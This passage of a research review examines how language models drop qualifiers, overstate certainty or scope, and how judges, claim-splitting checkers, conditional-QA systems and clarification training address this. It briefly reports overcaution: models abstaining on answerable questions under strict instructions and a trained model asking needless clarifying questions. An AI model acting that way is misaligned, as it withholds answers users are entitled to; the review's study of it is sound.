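The scores probably overstate the loss somewhat. In a check of 891 findings, the software extracted both the finding and its phrase correctly only 82% of the time. About a third of the findings are also at the "certainly absent" level, which isn't uncertainty in the ordinary sense. And a patient version that replaces "indeterminate" with "the doctors can't tell yet" preserves the meaning, but automatic scoring could easily miss that.

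Misunderstanding the phrases explains only part of the loss. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini to classify 500 of the findings directly, it chose the right level for 78% of them.

### Asking for accuracy

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to avoid inaccuracies, the models were more likely to produce generalized conclusions than when given the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The p-value of 0.020 was just below their threshold of 0.025. The effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek broadened 29 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts under the plain request and 67 when asked to avoid inaccuracies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 14 to 8.

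They suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to. A simpler possibility is that the request doesn't mention scope. "Dulaglutide is effective" may be accurate, so avoiding inaccuracies doesn't require adding the dose or keeping the past tense. Neither explanation accounts for the opposite results with Claude.

Prompts that name what to preserve have worked better. Du and colleagues' guarded prompt helped in every combination of model and task. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and preserve the certainty, in turn. Together, these lowered the share of findings with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced the changes, but those that remained still tended to increase certainty. The third largely removed this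 tendency, though about 40% of the outputs still raised or lowered the certainty.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to edit only grammar. Strict instructions can also reduce accuracy. In *MisleadQA*, telling models to use only applicable passages made some of them less accurate when given the correct passage.

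To preserve scope, Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense. They didn't test this. It would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, which depends heavily on tense, but a past-tense summary can still omit the dose. An instruction to name the population, dose, duration and comparison would be more useful, and the test should be whether the summary includes those details.

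### Why lower randomness helped in one study and hurt in another

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. The model gives each candidate word i a score, z_i, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature T of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lower values favour the most likely words. At 0, the formula no longer applies directly, and the model always takes the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding.

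In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. Greedy decoding increased distortion by 9 to 20%, mostly by making claims more certain, compared with sampling at a temperature of 1 from the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability.

These results are compatible, because a low temperature makes the model's favourite wording more frequent whether or not that wording is faithful. Suppose the source has "reduced" and the model is choosing between "reduced" and "reduces". The table shows how often it would choose the broader word, "reduces", if that word started with a probability of 40% or 60%:

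| Temperature | Starting at 40% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 64% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

A low temperature will reduce overgeneralization if models summarizing an abstract usually favour its original tense, but it will increase distortion if models rewriting a hedged sentence usually favour a firmer version. Neither study measured the probabilities of these wordings, so this explanation is untested. The studies also used different models, tasks and comparison temperatures, any of which could have contributed to the difference in results. Only 400 of Peters and Chin-Yee's 4,900 summaries were generated at temperature 0.

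Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to set the temperature to 0 for important summaries is therefore unsafe as a general rule. Du and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout, and with the plain prompt the models still failed to preserve the certainty of more than half the findings they mentioned. A low temperature also makes errors more repeatable, so someone who generates a summary twice to check it will probably get two versions that omit the same qualifier.

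## Checking whether a claim is broader than its source

Comparing a claim with its source is a better check than comparing it with a second summary, which may well omit the same qualifier. A language model can do this, but the usual question, whether the source supports the claim, is too loose to catch a lost qualifier. For example, a summary might give California's 2015 minimum wage but leave out the year. The state, the kind of wage and the amount would still match the source, so a lenient judge may decide that the source supports the sentence.

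Some scoring schemes have this leniency built in. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a study of how finely answers should cite their sources, gives a statement half credit if its citations support only part of it. The averaged score doesn't show whether the unsupported part was a minor detail or an important one, such as the dose. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which covers citations in scientific papers, has a separate category for claims that have some basis in the cited paper but go beyond it.

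### One passage, two claims

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model judges notice when a claim goes further than its evidence. Its benchmark, ForceBench, has 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but the passage supports only one of them. For example, one passage reports a trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus (a dangerously long seizure), and the overstated claim is about patients with status epilepticus in general. In 40 pairs the overstated claim drops a limit such as the population or jurisdiction, and in 39 it turns a dated statement into a current or timeless one. In the rest, it raises the certainty, makes a number more exact or turns an association into a cause.

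A judge should give the broader claim a lower score:

violation rate = (pairs where the broader claim scores as high as the other or higher) / (all pairs)

Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a combined violation rate of 47.2% when asked whether the passage supported the claim, and 24.5% when asked whether the evidence was strong enough for the claim's exact wording. Listing the five types of exaggeration made no further difference. A prompt with irrelevant criteria had a violation rate of 50.9%, slightly worse than the first prompt.

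A tie counts as a violation, so a judge fails if it rejects both claims or calls both "partially supported". These rates therefore don't measure how often judges accept overbroad claims. The researchers also chose passages with clear limits, so the test doesn't show how common overbroad claims are in real answers.

### Checking only the main point

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, suggest that models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if the evidence supports that part. A strict judge would treat a claim as a set of conditions c₁, …, cₙ and apply this rule to the evidence E:

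accept the claim if and only if E supports cᵢ for every i

Most existing tests can't distinguish the two procedures. Their false claims typically have a changed number or name in the most prominent part, so both procedures reject them. The researchers therefore wrote false claims whose main point is true, for example by overgeneralizing one of the conclusions behind the claim. These are the results on clinical trial reports for four of the eight commercial models, all since superseded, in percent:

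| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a true main point rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 |

All eight models did worse on the new false claims, both here and on scientific tables and charts. Telling Gemini 3 Flash to be stricter made it reject more of these false claims, but also more of the true ones.

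Many of the new claims can be shown to be false only by combining several pieces of evidence. Giving the models the relevant facts one by one didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts fit together did. This suggests that the models struggled to draw the inference, which is a different problem from overlooking a date or population stated in a single sentence. Neglect of the less prominent parts may therefore not be the main cause of their errors.

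### From a quotation to full support

*Verifiable by Construction* measured how often models can back their claims with quotations that support every detail. The researchers used four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from them, some asking for a fact, some describing a patient and some asking how to discuss a treatment. Fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question and wrote a short answer, with a quotation after each claim. The answers then went through three checks:

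1. Does the claim have a quotation?
2. Does the quotation appear word for word in the guideline, apart from formatting and marked omissions?
3. Does it support the claim? A judging model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and chose between full support, partial support, no support and contradiction.

Lenient support includes partial support, while strict support requires the quotations to back every point. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage:

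| Model | Has a quotation | Verbatim | Lenient support | Strict support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

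Claude Opus 5 is almost as good as the study's best model, GPT-5 mini, by the lenient standard, but less than half as good by the strict one. Many of the smallest models' claims had no quotation or an inaccurate one, which is a more basic problem.

Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which contain more details to support. Just over half of its quoted claims were 35 words or longer, and 28.1% of those had strict support, compared with 59.3% of its claims under 25 words. But GPT-5.4's rates for the same lengths were 72.1% and 81.0%, so length explains only part of the gap.

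### Sound claims with poor quotations

In most of Opus 5's partly supported claims, the part missing from the quotation had a basis in the guidelines. In one, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

The researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the sections each model had read for evidence for the unsupported part of each such claim. Software then checked that the text it returned was in the guideline. For Opus 5, the search found this evidence for 316 of 345 claims. Adding these to the 244 claims that already had strict support raises its score from 37.1% to 85.1% (560 of 658 claims). A low strict score is therefore weak evidence that a model is making things up. The score still matters to a doctor, who would have to find the missing evidence in the guideline.

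The instructions were part of the problem because they specified a short quotation. When the researchers instead requested a quotation that supported every point of the claim, Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5 mini's to 88.6%. Some of Opus 5's improvement may be due to chance, since it had scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeats with the original instructions.

### Four ways to fall short of a quotation

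The judge also classified each shortfall. The table applies the study's four categories to this invented quotation: "In adults with diabetes, a daily walk may be considered; walking is associated with lower blood pressure."

| Category | Definition | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope inflation | The quotation states a narrower population, and the claim widens it | "All adults may consider a daily walk." |
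| Strength inflation | The claim makes the same point more strongly or with more certainty | "Adults with diabetes should take a daily walk." |
| Causal upgrade | The quotation states an association, and the claim makes it a cause | "Walking lowers blood pressure." |
| Unsupported addition | The claim adds something on which the quotation is silent | "Adults with diabetes may consider a daily walk of 30 minutes." |

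Replacing "diabetes" with "kidney disease" would also be an unsupported addition. The judge could treat conditions stated in the question as part of the answer. If a nurse asks about a patient with diabetes, the answer "a daily walk may be considered" doesn't have to repeat the diagnosis.

Across all 14 models, the judge found 2,725 unsupported additions, 293 strength inflations, 115 scope inflations and 12 causal upgrades. Scope inflation made up about 4% of the shortfalls and affected 1.6% of the claims with a verbatim quotation.

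That count is uncertain because two other judging models, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5 mini, found 71 and 166 scope inflations in the same answers. Additions were by far the most common problem in all three models' results.

The definition also misses some lost qualifiers. Suppose a model quotes only "a daily walk may be considered" and writes that people may consider a daily walk. The judge marks the claim as fully supported because the quotation also omits "in adults with diabetes". In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) categorize such cases as "undercutters", where a passage supports a claim on its own but the surrounding text defeats it. They acknowledge that their own method doesn't solve the problem. A judge would need to read the text around the quotation and look for limits as well as support.

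### How well judges match people

Two of the researchers behind *Verifiable by Construction* labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the claims and the other on 89%, about as often as they agreed with each other (91%). Both agreed with the judge on all 30 claims it had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partially supported, they considered four or five fully supported, so the strict scores are probably a little too low. This check covered the level of support, not the four categories.

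Tests with planted errors can make checkers look better than they are. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes and checks scientific papers, caught every overly broad claim its developers had planted, in all three repetitions, with two false alarms. One of these claims extended a result from one dataset to two. But in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker set to catch 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of a harder set that people had labelled as unsupported. The easy mismatches paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the right paper, whereas when a claim loses a qualifier, the cited passage still nearly supports it.

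### Splitting a claim can remove its conditions

A stricter method is to split an answer into single facts and check each one. FActScore, a widely used method, does this and reports the share of facts that a trusted source supports. Splitting shows which part of an answer is wrong, but it can also separate a fact from its conditions. "In 2015, California's minimum wage was $9.00" might become "California's minimum wage was $9.00" and "The year was 2015". The wage claim has now lost its date, so the checker may reject a correct answer for an overgeneralization that the splitting introduced. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

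Medical advice is especially easy to distort when it is split into separate claims, because so much of it is conditional. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) cite a sentence saying that if certain tests are uncommon, doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore's method split it into two claims, that the tests are uncommon and that doctors may recommend a specialist. This turned the condition into a fact and removed it from the advice.

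The researchers wrote new instructions and examples for medical text. They checked the facts extracted from only three answers by hand. With FActScore's method, 22.7% of the facts had lost a condition or other modifier, compared with 10.3% (4 of 39) with the new instructions and examples. VeriScore, a method that keeps modifiers with their facts, lost none, but it extracted only 10 facts from the same answers.

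Dey and Collomosse measured how much accuracy small open models lose when they check a claim in parts. They divided claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and had the models find evidence for each part. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, this lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the evidence again against the whole claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten model-dataset combinations where splitting had reduced accuracy, this second check recovered about half the loss.

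### Rewriting facts so that they stand alone

Another remedy is to rewrite each fact with the context it needs. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes that a rewritten fact should make sense on its own and add as little as possible to the original.

The second criterion matters because added context also needs checking. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an example in which "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". Tarantino is a director, but a checker would rightly reject the new sentence because of the decade. The same set of biographies scored 33.0% on FActScore with splitting alone and 47.7% when a model split and rewrote the facts in one step, so scores from different methods aren't comparable. The paper's solution is to show the checker both versions and have it verify only the original fact, using the rewritten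 one as context.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a practical test of how much context a claim needs. The test is to write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version and compare the verdicts. Missing context is a problem if it changes the verdict. For example, someone might support government regulation of electric vehicles but oppose it in health care. A claim that they "support government regulations" could then fail fact-checking, even though the original sentence, about a podcast on electric vehicles, was true.

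The short version of a claim can get the same verdict as the full one but based on the wrong evidence. "Miller has been described as an architect" may pass because a John Miller designs buildings, even though the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore also check whether the evidence for the short version supports the full one.

### Keeping qualifiers attached

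Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep each qualifier attached to its fact but score it separately. One of their examples is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." TriQua stores this as a core fact (France has a population of 64.5 million) with two qualifiers (2026; excluding overseas departments). The checker sees all three together and marks the parts that are wrong:

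score = supported parts / all parts

If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3. VeriScore would give it 0, because it treats the whole sentence as one claim.

Partial credit makes sense for measuring how much of a long answer is accurate, but it is a poor way to measure whether an answer keeps the scope of its source. A wrong year may make the whole statement false but lowers the score by only a third. If the answer omits the year, there is no qualifier to mark as wrong, so the checker has to catch the omission when judging the core fact.

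On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by about 9. On longer and more abstract texts, a judging model rated 98.5% of TriQua's extracted facts as following from the original, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker, which reduces everything to a subject, a relation and an object.

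For short claims that came with their evidence, not splitting at all worked best. These are the F1 scores with two sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Method | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 81.5 |

TriQua lost points mainly by rejecting true claims, because it rejects a whole claim if any part is marked wrong. Splitting a claim into parts might help more when a checker has to find its own evidence, because it can search for each part separately, but this test supplied the evidence. A judge comparing a summary sentence with its source passage should therefore read the sentence whole and check that it keeps every condition in the passage.

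## Training models to state conditions or ask for missing ones

Training can aim to make models state a condition themselves or ask the user for the detail they lack, whereas a checker can catch a missing condition only after a model has written its answer. Much of the work on stating conditions uses British government web pages, where the answer to "Can I get this benefit?" often depends on facts the person hasn't mentioned.

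### An answer with its conditions

Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) built ConditionalQA, a dataset of 3,427 questions about such pages. For each question, a model receives the page and a short description of someone's situation. It must give every answer that could be correct and list the conditions that the description leaves open.

In one example, Ann lives in the UK and her husband has died of cancer. She asks whether she is eligible for a Funeral Expenses Payment. The page has these rules, among others:

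| Rule | Ann's situation | Place in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant was the partner, a close relative or a close friend of the person who died | She was his wife | None, since she meets it |
| The applicant is arranging a funeral in the UK | Not stated | Condition for "yes" |
| The applicant might not get the payment if another close relative is in work | Not stated | Condition for "no" |

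The expected output is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work. This answer is slightly imprecise, because if the funeral is in the UK and her husband's brother has a job, both conditions hold and the two answers contradict each other.

The question writers saw only a table of contents and the opening of each page, so they left out details much as real applicants do. For 325 of the questions, other workers took an existing question and moved one of its conditions into the person's situation. This produced pairs of nearly identical situations that need different answers.

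### Scoring the answer and conditions together

The joint score for a single answer multiplies two numbers:

joint score = exact match of the answer (0 or 1) × F1 of the listed conditions

Suppose a model answers "yes" to Ann and lists two conditions, the UK funeral and her relationship to the deceased. Only the funeral belongs there, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. Suppose it also answers "no" with no condition, which has an F1 of 0. The score for the question is the average over the two expected answers:

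(1 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 1/3

The model would score 1 on the answers alone. To discourage guessing, the formula multiplies the score by e^(1 − m/n) if the model gives more answers (m) than expected (n).

If an answer needs no conditions and the model lists none, F1 counts as 1. About three quarters of the answerable questions have no open conditions, so a model can do fairly well by never stating any. All three systems that Sun and colleagues tested in 2021 got their best overall scores this way. The table gives exact-match scores in percent for the best of these systems, for the 2022 model TReasoner, and for people who answered a sample of 80 questions.

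| | All questions, answers only | All questions, joint | Conditional questions, answers only | Conditional questions, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2021 system | 44.4 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 4.7 |
| TReasoner (2022) | 57.2 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 12.5 |
| People | 82.6 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 48.3 |

The 2021 score of 4.7 is above zero only because some questions have one answer with conditions and another without. The systems from that year are now outdated, but the human scores still show that 100 is not a realistic target. People got a joint score of only 48.3 on the conditional questions, perhaps because the test requires the exact lines of the page that the annotators chose, and careful readers can disagree about those.

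### "All of" and "any of"

A model can't find the open conditions by checking each rule separately, because the rules interact. Ann was her husband's partner, so it makes no difference whether she was also a close friend. Each condition can be true, false or unknown, and the result depends on the kind of group it belongs to:

| Group | Met | Not met | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of these | Every condition is true | At least one is false | None is false, at least one is unknown |
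| Any of these | At least one is true | Every condition is false | None is true, at least one is unknown |

If a group is still open, its unknown conditions are the ones to list in the answer or ask about.

*Reasoning over Logically Interacted Conditions for Question Answering* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2022) introduces TReasoner, a model that learns from examples how conditions interact. One part of the model reads each condition separately, alongside the question. Another part then compares all the conditions, so the model can learn that one true condition in an "any of" group makes the others irrelevant. The groups in ConditionalQA aren't labelled, so the model had to infer each group's type from wording such as "if both".

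TReasoner raised the joint score on conditional questions from 4.7 to 12.5, but it still seldom gave a correct answer with the right conditions. On ShARC, a dataset of short rule texts where the right response may be a follow-up question, it chose correctly between "yes", "no", "irrelevant" and asking a question 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best earlier model.

Hussain, Dakle and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards leveraging LLMs for Conditional QA* that larger models fine-tuned on the task could beat the earlier best results on some question types.

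### Leaving the logic to a program

A language model doesn't have to do the logic itself. Lin, Lai and Feng (2024), in *Chain of Condition*, used prompts and a short program instead of further training. Their method has four steps:

1. The model marks the conditions on the page and labels each group "and" or "or".
2. It decides whether the person's situation satisfies each condition, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The prompt includes the surrounding subsection, because a list item such as "is the biological father of the child" doesn't make clear who "is" refers to.
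3. A Python program combines the verdicts and works out which conditions are still open.
4. The model writes the answer, with the verdicts in its prompt.

These are the exact-match scores in percent:

| Model | Text supplied | Answers only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Passages found by a search | 56.6 | 42.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Whole page | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sections containing the evidence | 64.6 | 52.9 |
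| GPT-4 | Sections containing the evidence | 70.8 | 56.9 |

When GPT-3.5 had to combine the verdicts itself instead of leaving that to the program, its joint score fell from 52.9 to 36.7, while its score for the answers alone stayed at 64.6. Treating every group as "or" lowered the joint score to 40.1, and treating every group as "and" lowered it to 48.9.

The method was much less successful on questions that have open conditions. GPT-3.5 got a joint score of 18.9 on these, compared with 13.5 using the best alternative prompt. Its overall score was much higher mainly because most questions need no conditions.

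Lin and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, given the whole page, outscored all the trained models, including TReasoner, which scored 46.1. The margin is small, and the comparison is rough because they tested GPT-3.5 on the dataset's public development questions, while TReasoner's score seems to come from the separate test questions.

GPT-4's 56.9 (63.0 with credit for partly correct wording) appears to be the best published joint score, although GPT-4 is several generations old and current models would probably do better. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that turns the pages into a network of linked facts and searches both the network and the original text. With GPT-4o, it reached an average F1 of 67.6 on 271 ConditionalQA questions, compared with 62.3 for ordinary retrieval. That result can't be ranked against GPT-4's because KGCaRe had to retrieve its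 own evidence. On conditional questions it scored 48.9, better than ordinary retrieval (45.3) but slightly below an earlier system by some of the same researchers (52.0).

A system that can identify which conditions are unresolved can also ask about them. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025) describes a system that splits a policy into yes-or-no questions, combines the answers with three-valued logic, and asks the user a follow-up question if the result is still undetermined.

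### Finding conditions in search results

Unlike a benefits page, the sources for an ordinary question usually don't list the conditions its answer depends on. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find them. In an early version of its dataset, each of 200 ambiguous questions comes with 20 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o read the passages and drafted a list of conditions, each with its answer and supporting passages, and people then corrected the drafts.

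For "Who was the king of England in 1688?", the answers are James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. (William accepted the crown in February 1689 by the modern calendar. England's calendar at the time still made it 1688, so the answer also depends on a condition that the example doesn't mention.)

The researchers compared answers written without conditions, answers written after the model had listed its own conditions, and answers written with the reference conditions supplied. A judging model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the reference answers. Three of the small models they tested had these average scores:

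| Model | No conditions | Its own conditions | Reference conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Listing conditions first roughly doubled the scores, probably in part because the answers became more complete. The reference has an answer for each condition, so a model that correctly names only James II loses points. The reference conditions also reveal which answers will earn points. The results are therefore better evidence that stating conditions makes answers more complete than that it makes each answer more accurate.

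The conditions that models found themselves were often poorly sourced, and a condition such as "before December 1688" is of little use if the reader can't check where it came from. When models worked from their own conditions, their citations included only 4 to 8% of the passages in the reference. With the reference conditions, most models reached about 20%.

### Rewarding useful questions

Listing every version is impractical when there are hundreds, so a model may do better to ask. Su and Cardie found that models seldom asked by default. A prompt that tells them to ask can make them ask all the time. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead used a reinforcement learning method they call CIGAsk. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

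The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about tables and text from financial reports, 16% of which are ambiguous. One question is about a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o played the user and was given 2019 as the intended year. A model that had only been prompted asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

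The training reward has three parts:

reward = F1 of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + bonus for when to ask

The information gain measures how much the user's reply to a question helps:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

P comes from a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. Suppose "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 10% to 40%. The gain is log(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 1.39, which adds about 0.42 to the reward. A reply that only repeats the original question leaves the probability at 10% and adds nothing. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 so that no single question dominates.

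Information gain can't teach a model to ask if it never tries, so the bonus depends on whether annotators had labelled the question ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Training compares five attempts at the same question, so the difference within each row matters. Asking for clarification scores 0.6 more than not asking when the question is ambiguous, while not asking scores 0.3 more when the question is clear. The bonus therefore discourages failing to ask a necessary question more strongly than asking an unnecessary one.

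### What each reward contributes

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, with and without each part. The table gives the results on 1,952 PACIFIC questions. The last two columns show how often the model asked for clarification.

| Training | F1 of final answer | F1 when it asked | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
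| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mostly affects how often the model asks questions, and the information gain mostly affects how useful those questions are. Before reinforcement learning, ordinary training on example answers and conversations had produced a model that scored 0.581 and never asked. Calculating the gain with the model being trained instead of the frozen copy lowered F1 to 0.607.

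The best reported F1 on PACIFIC is 0.795. The strongest earlier system scored 0.726, or 0.787 when the ambiguous questions were identified for it, but it used a different base model and test procedure. The top system's base model was Gemma 2 9B, and CIGAsk scored 0.774 with the same model.

Every figure comes from a single training run, and some of the results are hard to explain without chance. F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3, and 0.703 with 0.5. Repeated runs would show how much of the advantage at 0.3 is real.

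Roughly three in five of the model's clarifying questions are unnecessary. Out of 100 PACIFIC questions, about 16 are ambiguous, and the model asks for clarification on about 14 of those, but it also asks on about 22 of the 84 clear ones. *MisleadQA*'s strict instruction caused the same kind of excess caution, making models abstain on questions they could answer.

Training doesn't always have this effect. The Gemma version asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones. The Qwen version also asked less often on general knowledge, requesting clarification on 5.6% of one set of trivia questions and 9.4% of the real search queries in NQ-Open. For the query "who won oscar for best director this month", it asked which year the user meant.

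### Asking for the missing country

The missing condition can also be a place. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) uses questions about pictures where the answer depends on something the picture doesn't show. In one, a driver asks whether driving in the left lane is legal, which depends on the country.

Their system uses one model to decide whether to ask and another to write the question. Training rewards the second model for several things, including:

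- a short question that ends in a question mark
- words suited to the missing detail, such as "country" or "city" for a cultural one
- similarity to a question that a person had approved
- a reply from the user that changes the final answer.

The last reward is weaker than CIGAsk's information gain because it is given for any change in the answer, even from right to wrong. The reward for words such as "country" could also encourage a model to mention them when they don't help. The researchers knew of the general risk and used final-answer accuracy as their main measure.

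Accuracy improved on ClearVQA, a separate set of picture questions. The largest of the three small trained models answered 8.3% correctly without help, 20.5% when it always asked a question first, and 34.5% when it chose whether to ask. Perfect decisions about when to ask would have raised its accuracy to 41.8%, so most of the remaining errors have other causes, such as unhelpful questions or poor use of the replies.

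The driving question is one of the failures, because the trained system asked about the wrong condition. It asked whether the road was one-way or two-way and, when told it was two-way, declared the driving illegal without asking which country the road was in. A user in Britain would have answered an extra question and still received an answer for another country.

### Ask, or state the assumption?

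Neither training study compared asking with the simplest alternative, which is to answer and state the assumed scope. CIGAsk's instructions rule this out by requiring the final answer to contain "ONLY the value, no explanation", so the model couldn't write "73,260, assuming you mean 2019". CIGAsk's results show that asking works better than guessing without stating the assumed scope, but not whether it works better than guessing and stating it.

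A simple calculation favours stating the assumption in many everyday cases. Let p be the share of users for whom the model's assumed scope is right:

- If the model asks, every user has to send one more message.
- If it answers and states its assumption, only a share 1 − p has to, provided that the rest of the users notice the assumption is correct and the others notice it is wrong.

If 80% of people who ask about California's minimum wage want today's statewide rate, giving that rate and stating the assumption saves them a message. Asking is better if even the most likely scope is improbable, as with the tenant whose state determines the deadline to file a claim. It is also better if people may act on the answer before they notice the stated assumption, or if a wrong attempt is slow or expensive.

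Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, put the underlying principle in general terms:

value of a question = expected benefit of the best response after the user replies − expected benefit of the best response now

A clarifying question is worth asking if it is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the trouble it causes the user. Asking for the year doesn't help if the answer is the same for every likely year, as with the Texas minimum wage.

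One study looked at image generation, where there is rarely an obvious default because a short request could describe countless pictures. It trained a small model to recover hidden details of a picture by asking about them, with no more questions allowed than there were hidden details. When a simulated user answered every question, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When no questions were allowed, training made almost no difference, so the gain came from asking rather than from better guesses.

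The trained models asked longer questions, by about 22 to 37 words each in the tests with a fixed number of questions. When the models could decide when to stop, they stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience partway through, expecting it to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

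Unlike the other two studies, this one also tested its model with real users. In 456 sessions with 76 people who could stop whenever they liked, the trained model helped them match a target picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. This suggests that skills learned from simulated users can carry over to people. But the participants were looking at the target picture as they answered, so they could easily supply any detail the model asked for.

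CIGAsk used GPT-4o as a similarly well-informed simulated user. GPT-4o received the full intended question and instructions to answer briefly and push back if the model's question was vague. The method depended on reliable replies. When a much weaker model with 3 billion parameters played the user, F1 fell to 0.677 and the trained model asked about only 46.2% of the ambiguous questions. The weaker model's replies matched the intended meaning in only one of eight conversations checked. In the picture study, GPT-4o had to invent a plausible reply from the image, so its answer about a country could be wrong.

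Real users may not be able to answer a clarifying question. Ann may not know whether her husband's brother has a job, and a patient who asks about a dose may not know their kidney function. The model would then still need to explain how the answer depends on the missing fact and how to find that fact out. Training that rewards only final answers with a single correct value gives a model no practice at this.

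## Training that ties facts to dates and sources

Asking a user which year they mean helps little if the model then gives the figure for a different year. To answer correctly, the model must have learned that California's minimum wage was $9.00 in 2015 and $10.00 in 2016, not just that both figures often follow the words "California's minimum wage is". Training therefore aims to teach the model v(s), the value at a given scope, instead of a value on its own.

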